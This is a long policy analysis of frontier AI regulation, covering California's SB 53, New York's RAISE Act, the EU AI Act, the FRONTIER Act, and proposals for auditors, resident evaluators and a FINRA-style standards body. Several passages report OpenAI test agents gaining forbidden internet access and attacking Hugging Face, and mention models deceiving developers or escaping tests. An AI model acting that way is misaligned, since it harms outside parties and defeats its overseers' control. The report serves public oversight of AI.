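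Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This resembles car makers' self-certification, except that AI developers write their own standards instead of meeting ones set by NHTSA, so a company that promises little can comply easily. A company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes its reasons, so the law would not have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from loosening their commitments.

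The law's reporting duty also has a gap. Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as the part covering a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

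SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a model's release. The California Assembly's analysis calls the law's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the final version does not. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was too broad and not specific enough, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 bring the act close to California's law.

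The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The law also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without passing another law. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, on the same broad subjects.

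California has also started to set up outside checks. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. But mandatory outside oversight is still only a recommendation, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

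### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power than the American state laws do. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act also requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk", including those above the computing threshold described earlier, to notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the models pose systemic risk.

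The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way of complying, as with the FAA's guidance on system failures.

The Commission does not approve models before release. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This system is more like American car regulation than drug approval, because the developer judges its own compliance first and the regulator can intervene later.

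In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

An example shows how much the penalties differ. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could gain $50 million by releasing a model 30 days early, without running the tests it promised in its framework. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

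| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty if the chance of being caught is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | $0.1m |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30m | $3m |
| EU AI Act | $600m | $60m |

Only the EU's maximum fine exceeds the gain. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the deterrent is probably weaker than the table suggests, although fines could add up if a developer commits several violations at once. A large company that follows SB 53 probably does so more to protect its reputation, or because it intended to run the tests anyway, than for fear of a $1 million fine.

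### What the President has done

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI while relying mostly on voluntary measures of its own. In December 2025 the President ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Preempting, or displacing, state law generally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and a court decides whether the state and federal laws conflict.

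The June 2026 order did not give developers binding safety duties either. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes directives on protecting government computers and a cybersecurity clearinghouse that companies can choose to join.

Yet the federal government can stop a model in some circumstances, as it showed later that month when the administration suspended access to Fable 5. The administration acted under a law that Congress wrote to control exports. That law does not specify which tests a model must pass, so a developer would find it hard to prepare for such an order or to show that the danger had gone.

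### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members of the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers would also have to meet the requirements of the lower ones.

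| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

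The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The verifier's review would correct the main weakness of SB 53. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for every framework, so companies would no longer decide for themselves what to promise.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could pass this test while cutting corners. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion precaution would reduce that harm to $2 billion. The model would pass without the precaution, but leaving it out would cost society a net $7 billion. British regulators would normally expect the company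 to take a precaution that cheap. The Commerce Department could address some of these cases through its minimum requirements, but the bill doesn't require it to.

Another weakness is that officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. They could exempt models that had become ordinary. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, as the earlier example of computing needs halving each year suggests, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

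The bill's reporting rule is stronger than California's. It counts loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, and it requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The bill does not define loss of control precisely, but it might have required OpenAI to report its agents' forbidden internet access within 72 hours of noticing it in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report might have prompted someone to ask why the tests were continuing.

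**Emergency orders.** The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a proposal to let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day.

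These limits should make it harder for officials to use the power for political ends. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which might prevent another suspension like Fable 5's. But the danger would have to meet the bill's definition of catastrophe, which uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as SB 53. Officials might have struggled to show that OpenAI's test agents posed such a danger in July, since Amodei considers the economic damage from their attack minimal.

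In November 2026 Trahan set out revisions that would add corrective orders and a new office in the Commerce Department. Corrective orders would let officials do more than recommend a change without suspending a model. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared congressional committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

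### Should states be able to go further?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act first published a broader draft in June, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. After criticism, the sponsors narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover. This change persuaded the consumer group Public Knowledge to support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

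The FRONTIER Act would still stop states from imposing their own requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. This part is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States would keep their general laws and their rules on child safety. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business.

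The federal FRONTIER Act would be stronger than California's SB 53 as it stands, because SB 53 has no compulsory audits or emergency powers. But California is already considering further measures. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown. It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

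The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly block the recommended testing by outsiders, because it reserves that subject for the federal government. It is less clear whether the Act would also block the shutdown power or the cap on self-improvement, because the bill's summary doesn't mention either.

The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking expert comments on the text, so it is too early to compare its powers closely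 with the FRONTIER Act's.

More than a dozen advocacy groups asked the Senate for the same kind of floor in September. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, also asks for mandatory audits and for standards written by the government instead of AI companies. A floor would protect the public if the federal rules proved weak or officials failed to enforce them. It would also let states try different methods, but developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

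A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An emergency power is easier to agree on than a licensing system because it places no burden on developers until officials use it. But it works only if officials learn of the danger in time, and it does little about open-weight models.

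### Proposals that copy older industries

Some people want AI rules modelled on those for aircraft, medicines or nuclear plants. These proposals differ most in who has to show whether a model is safe, and when.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing for AI models above a computing threshold, citing the Federal Aviation Administration as an example. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test each model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research in ways that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wants limits on this power, to prevent political favouritism.

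Amodei's proposal is less strict than the FAA's system because it seems to require testing but leave it to the government to object if it dislikes the results, as the FDA had to under the 1938 drug law. The difference would matter most when the evidence was unclear, because the developer would have to wait under a system like the FAA's but might be able to go ahead under Amodei's.

Because the proposal covers only these four areas, officials could not use it to block a model for giving biased answers or putting people out of work. This narrow scope makes the power harder to abuse and the testing more manageable, but someone would have to update the list of areas if a new danger appeared.

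**Medicines.** Hinton's proposal of October 2026 goes further and would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Nobody could meet that requirement if it were taken literally, because tests cannot rule out rare failures. But the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks rather than requiring proof that it is harmless.

The FRONTIER Act already weighs a model's risks against its benefits, but it gives officials no general power to refuse a release when the risks are greater. Adding that power would bring the bill close to drug approval, but regulators would have to either add up the benefits of a model's many uses or approve it for a few uses at a time.

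*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a government scale of hazard levels for AI models, each with its own required safeguards. The scale copies the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would work inside the AI companies, as federal staff already do at large banks and nuclear plants.

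This would spare harmless models from expensive rules, and examiners could see problems during training and testing that a check before release would miss. Many AI companies already match their safeguards to a model's abilities, but they choose the levels themselves. It is hard to decide which level a model belongs in. The hazard category of a nuclear facility depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Nobody can yet measure a model's danger that directly, and further training can change it after the level is set.

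Amodei thinks that the most powerful models may eventually, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear materials more than airliners, because they would threaten humanity as a whole. He would save stricter measures for that point and design policies for the dangers now emerging. This approach works only if governments recognise the change in time and act quickly. Congress has not yet passed even the transparency rules that Anthropic has supported since 2025.

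### Which tools do the laws use?

The table classifies the main laws and proposals by the tools they rely on.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main tools | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, and self-certification against the developer's own framework | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure, and self-certification against the developer's own framework | Nobody |
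| EU AI Act | In force | Disclosure, standards, self-certification and recall | The European Commission, after release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Disclosure, standards, audit and emergency suspension | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of a bill | Disclosure, standards, outside checks and emergency suspension | The federal government, in an emergency |
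| California's recommendations | Not yet a bill | Standards, independent testing and emergency suspension | The state, in an emergency |
| Amodei's proposal | Not law | Third-party testing, security standards, and a power to block or recall | The government, before or after release |
| Hinton's proposal | Not law | Approval | A regulator, before release |
| Nuclear-style framework | Not law | Standards set by hazard level, and resident examiners | Not specified |

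The American laws depend almost entirely on disclosure and on companies' own promises. Disclosure is useful because it gives courts, journalists and customers statements they can hold a company to, and Amodei argues that it was the right first step while the risks were hard to define. But it works only if someone who reads the documents can put pressure on the developer. A hospital that never bought the model cannot threaten to stop buying it, so disclosure gives the least protection to the outsiders whose losses are the main reason to regulate.

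The EU has gone further by combining standards with a power to recall models, but developers still make the first judgement about their own models. Among the proposals in the table, only Amodei's and Hinton's clearly include a general power to block a release.

### Is AI less regulated than food or hairdressing?

Many existing laws apply to AI. Campaigners often say that AI companies face fewer rules than a sandwich shop or a hairdresser, which is wrong if it means that few laws apply to them. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers about an AI product, as with any other product. Discrimination law still binds employers and banks when they use AI. The FDA reviews many AI-based medical devices before sale, and NHTSA can recall a robotaxi. People who suffer harm can sue, and Florida is using product law against ChatGPT.

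Some states have added many AI-specific laws. California enacted more than a dozen in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Its laws now cover companion chatbots, deepfakes, privacy and the government's own use of AI, among other subjects. Italy's privacy regulator used a general privacy law to block ChatGPT for about a month in 2023.

The claim is much closer to the truth for building and releasing a frontier model. A company in California can release one without a licence, an inspection or a safety standard written by the government, and SB 53 gives no official the power to withdraw it. By contrast, a new hairdresser in California needs about 1,000 hours of training and a licence before serving a customer. A restaurant needs a permit, and health inspectors can visit without warning and close it the same day. The FDA can order a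 recall of contaminated food.

Food law also shows that regulation can be strict without requiring approval of every product. A company can usually sell a new biscuit without asking the FDA, although it may need permission for a new additive. Officials rely instead on hygiene standards, inspections and recalls. The FRONTIER Act would regulate AI developers more like this, though the power it grants to stop a model would be much narrower than a health inspector's power to close a kitchen.

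## Who should inspect AI developers, and who should pay the inspectors?

AI developers usually decide who tests their models, whereas a restaurant cannot choose its own health inspector. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside testers get access only if the company agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. This arrangement is one kind of third-party assessment, meaning testing or auditing by an outside body. The table compares four ways to organise it.

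| Arrangement | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | The government | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory fees | OSHA's workplace inspectors | Too few experts, or political pressure |
| Private auditors chosen by the firm | The firm | The firm | Company accounts, and most outside testing of AI | Auditors go easy on firms to keep their business |
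| Private auditors assigned by the government | The government | A common pool | A trial in Gujarat, India | Too few qualified auditors |
| Industry body under public supervision | The body | Member firms | The American stockbrokers' regulator | The industry controls its own regulator |

Boeing had more control than any of these arrangements would give a firm, because its own employees did much of the checking for the FAA.

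### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors who file false reports can lose their certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. An auditor who took every measurement would usually have lost money, so many evidently skipped some.

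*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on all 473 factories required to use these private auditors in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system with four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
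2. A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, engineers re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for all pollutants together, calculated from the paper's estimates.

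| | Factory chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the old system tended to report figures just below the limit, which looked legal but did not arouse suspicion. For fine dust from boilers, they reported 73% of factories at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

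Under the new system, auditors reported pollution that was 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports across the two systems. This suggests that auditors reported more honestly because their incentives changed, rather than because more honest people were selected.

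Actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the factories for violations and cut off water or electricity to about 10%. Accurate audits might have achieved little without the threat of such penalties.

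Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They think the changes reinforce one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, for example, they could still invent the figures. The common pool also used money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how well a pool funded by industry would work.

Some of this would be harder with AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model, so there would sometimes be few auditors to assign at random. Engineers can also measure smoke more objectively than anyone can measure a model's danger. But a second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests, or check that the safeguards in the auditor's report exist. A government could also choose each developer's auditor from a short list, which would at least stop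 developers from hiring the most lenient auditor.

### What an AI auditor would need

An auditor who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the company ignored a warning while building it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, therefore recommends auditing the whole company. Auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training process, the company's decision-making records and its staff. They would also see how the company divides its computing power, which could show how much goes to safety and how much to making its models more capable.

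The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best outside assessments today, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, auditors would see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them, and consider risks across the whole company. The paper recommends that the leading developers move to this level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, which even the FAA could not do with Boeing.

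Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret, since a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on company premises. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. Each conclusion would lapse once the conditions it depended on changed, for example when the company released a new version.

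**Expertise.** Few auditing organisations understand AI training, computer security and corporate governance equally well. The paper suggests that several could work together on one audit. It also proposes a non-profit body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones, modelled on the board that has overseen American accountants since the Enron scandal. One weakness of that model is that public companies still choose and pay their own accountants. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform did not require it.

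A developer can retaliate against a critical assessor by not inviting it back. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that the group doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, so it could survive losing them. An assessor whose work requires privileged access might not survive that loss. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit to several years of funding and access in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice.

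In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These include a way to report failed safety checks to the right outsiders and a requirement that companies fix the problems. Boeing's authorised employees had no duty to tell the FAA about the slow response in the simulator. An AI auditor's contract could even forbid the auditor to disclose a similar finding, unless the law overrode it.

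Such a duty would be easiest to apply to facts, like an agent escaping from a test or someone switching off a safeguard. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. If auditors had to report every result that might indicate danger, they could overwhelm a regulator with false alarms.

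### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA also licenses stockbrokers and that its members' fees pay for its work. The SEC, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be in the majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

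Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. It would eventually write its own secret tests. Once the tests proved reliable, developers would have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States, including open-weight and foreign models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

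Under this plan, an industry-funded body could pay experts well, buy the computing power for large tests, and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. The plan also appeals to people who disagree about regulation. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation.

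While membership is voluntary, though, the new body would lack FINRA's most important power, which is to put a firm out of business by expelling it. FINRA can do this because federal law requires almost all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. A company expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. Congress designed that authority for securities markets, so it would probably have to pass a new law before an AI body could compel anyone.

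This matters for the developer in the previous section's example, which has annual revenue of $20 billion and could gain $50 million by skipping tests. Suppose half its revenue came from the United States. If the body could bar it from the American market for a week, the developer would lose about $190 million in sales, so a 30% chance of that penalty would outweigh the gain. If the body could only expel it, the developer would lose whatever its membership was worth to customers and investors, which might be very little.

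Legal power doesn't guarantee strict enforcement either. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, although SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes and may be inclined to find fault.

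FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber those from industry. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public members can have or develop conflicts of interest too. They compare industry-funded AI evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment, but not for writing the safety standards.

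The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a clear plan for making them compulsory. In his proposal, Hassabis says only that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests have proved effective. He doesn't specify who would decide this or by when, so companies that disliked the tests could keep arguing that the tests weren't ready.

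The government's part in the plan has since become doubtful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes OpenAI's confirmation of the talks on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

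According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA would support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, and did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to competitors.

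Self-regulation has worked better for American nuclear plants than for chemical companies, possibly because the nuclear plants also have a public supervisor. Without one, SAFA could still be useful, because shared definitions and incident reports would make it easier for a later regulator to start work. But the companies writing the standards would also have to meet them, and could leave if the standards became expensive.

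### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its rivals. Amodei cited the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

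Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, and a bank that ignores them faces heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. He also argues that if AI companies paid evaluators as much as their own engineers, the evaluators would depend on the companies they were judging, and that if evaluators earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at those companies.

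Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, one of the groups Amodei suggested, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This seems true of voluntary access. But Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already proposed giving the government power to block releases.

Evaluators without formal power have sometimes published findings that companies would not have welcomed, as METR did about Anthropic's staff survey and its researchers did about the Hugging Face attack. But the terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so an investigation that relies on voluntary access can fail to examine whether a company was careless.

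Evaluators can also help others impose penalties. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but the state first has to learn of the breach, which someone inside the company would be much more likely to notice. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet. An outside evaluator working alongside that team might have recognised how serious this was, and could have warned a regulator if the contract allowed it.

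The Gujarat experiment supports Karpf's view that penalties matter, since the factories that cleaned up faced a regulator that could shut them down. It also suggests that an evaluator's independence depends heavily on who can hire and dismiss them. Embedded evaluators would be more credible if a government body chose them, paid them from a common pool and had others recheck a sample of their work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* also cites the Pentagon as a precedent for its resident examiners, since the Pentagon stations its own staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens.

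### Can governments hire enough experts?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American government's main tester of AI models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). According to 李, some of the people planning SAFA doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

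CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration replaced its first choice as director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The first case shows how hard it is to find a director who understands frontier AI and has no ties to the companies that build it. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the best candidates, but a waiting period or a rule against judging a former employer would exclude fewer.

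Politics could also affect the tests. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under White House control. An administration could delay the models of a company it disliked, or overlook faults in the models of a company it favoured. Private auditors would reduce this danger, but officials could still pressure them if they accredited the auditors or chose which one inspected each company.

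Pay is a simpler problem. The standard federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000, and writes that its competitors offer top engineers at least $10 million. Some experts will accept less to work in the public interest, but a government tester that relied on them would probably lose many of them as they gained experience.

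AI companies could easily afford better-paid inspectors. Suppose a public body employed 200 experts at a cost of $600,000 each a year, or $120 million in total. Five developers with annual revenue of $20 billion each could cover this with a levy of 0.12%, although computing power for the tests would cost extra. The FDA already charges drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the companies cannot choose who reviews their drugs. A compulsory levy would work the same way, but Congress would have to let the body pay more than the usual federal salary.

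Government staff are hard to replace for some tests. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires secret knowledge, and the answer may need to be secret too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They suggest that a small group with security clearances use intelligence about threats to improve tests that others write. Private auditors could then handle most of the other work, such as checking a company's monitoring and interviewing its staff.

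Government testers can find serious problems when they get access, as the UK AI Security Institute has shown. But CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary, so better pay would not help it if a company refused access. An OSHA inspector, by contrast, can get a warrant if an employer refuses entry.

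## Would regulating AI cost more than it saves?

A safety rule can prevent some harm and still not be worth adopting. It might delay useful products, shield the largest companies from competition, or help less careful developers abroad. Governments might also get more safety for their money by regulating how people use AI, or by strengthening the systems it could damage.

### The cost of paperwork and the cost of waiting

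Opponents of pre-release checks, such as the Center for Data Innovation, fear that the checks would delay useful AI. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, adds that lawmakers are rushing to regulate AI without studying the economic effects. The published estimates of compliance costs cover very different rules.

| Rule | Who would have to comply | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
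| Proposed US reporting rule (2024) | Up to 15 frontier developers | 333 hours a year each |
| Draft EU rules for general-purpose models (2023) | Developers of large models | €0.8m to €1.4m per model |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Makers of products such as software that screens job applicants | About $600,000 at first, then $100,000 a year |
| California's AB 1018 (2025 bill) | Firms that use software to make important decisions about people | $2m to $6m per firm over ten years |

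The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that compliance would cost €1.4 million for a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, or 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion. Its estimates assume that five extra staff spend three to five months testing each model, and that the developer fails the first outside evaluation and pays for a second. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it based its estimates on a draft of the Act, not the final law.

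Its percentage also understates the burden of compliance, because it counts the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again for other models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training such a model at about $100 million, which would raise the share to roughly 1.5%. But training budgets have grown quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a 2024 prediction of about $1 billion for that year's frontier models and perhaps $10 billion for the next generation. At $10 billion, the same compliance work would cost about 0.015% of the training budget.

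Some estimates for other AI systems are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that the EU's AI Act accounts for up to 17% of a system's cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports the German statistical office's estimate of the cost for high-risk systems, which would also be a serious expense for a small firm with one product. Neither cost would matter much to a company training frontier models.

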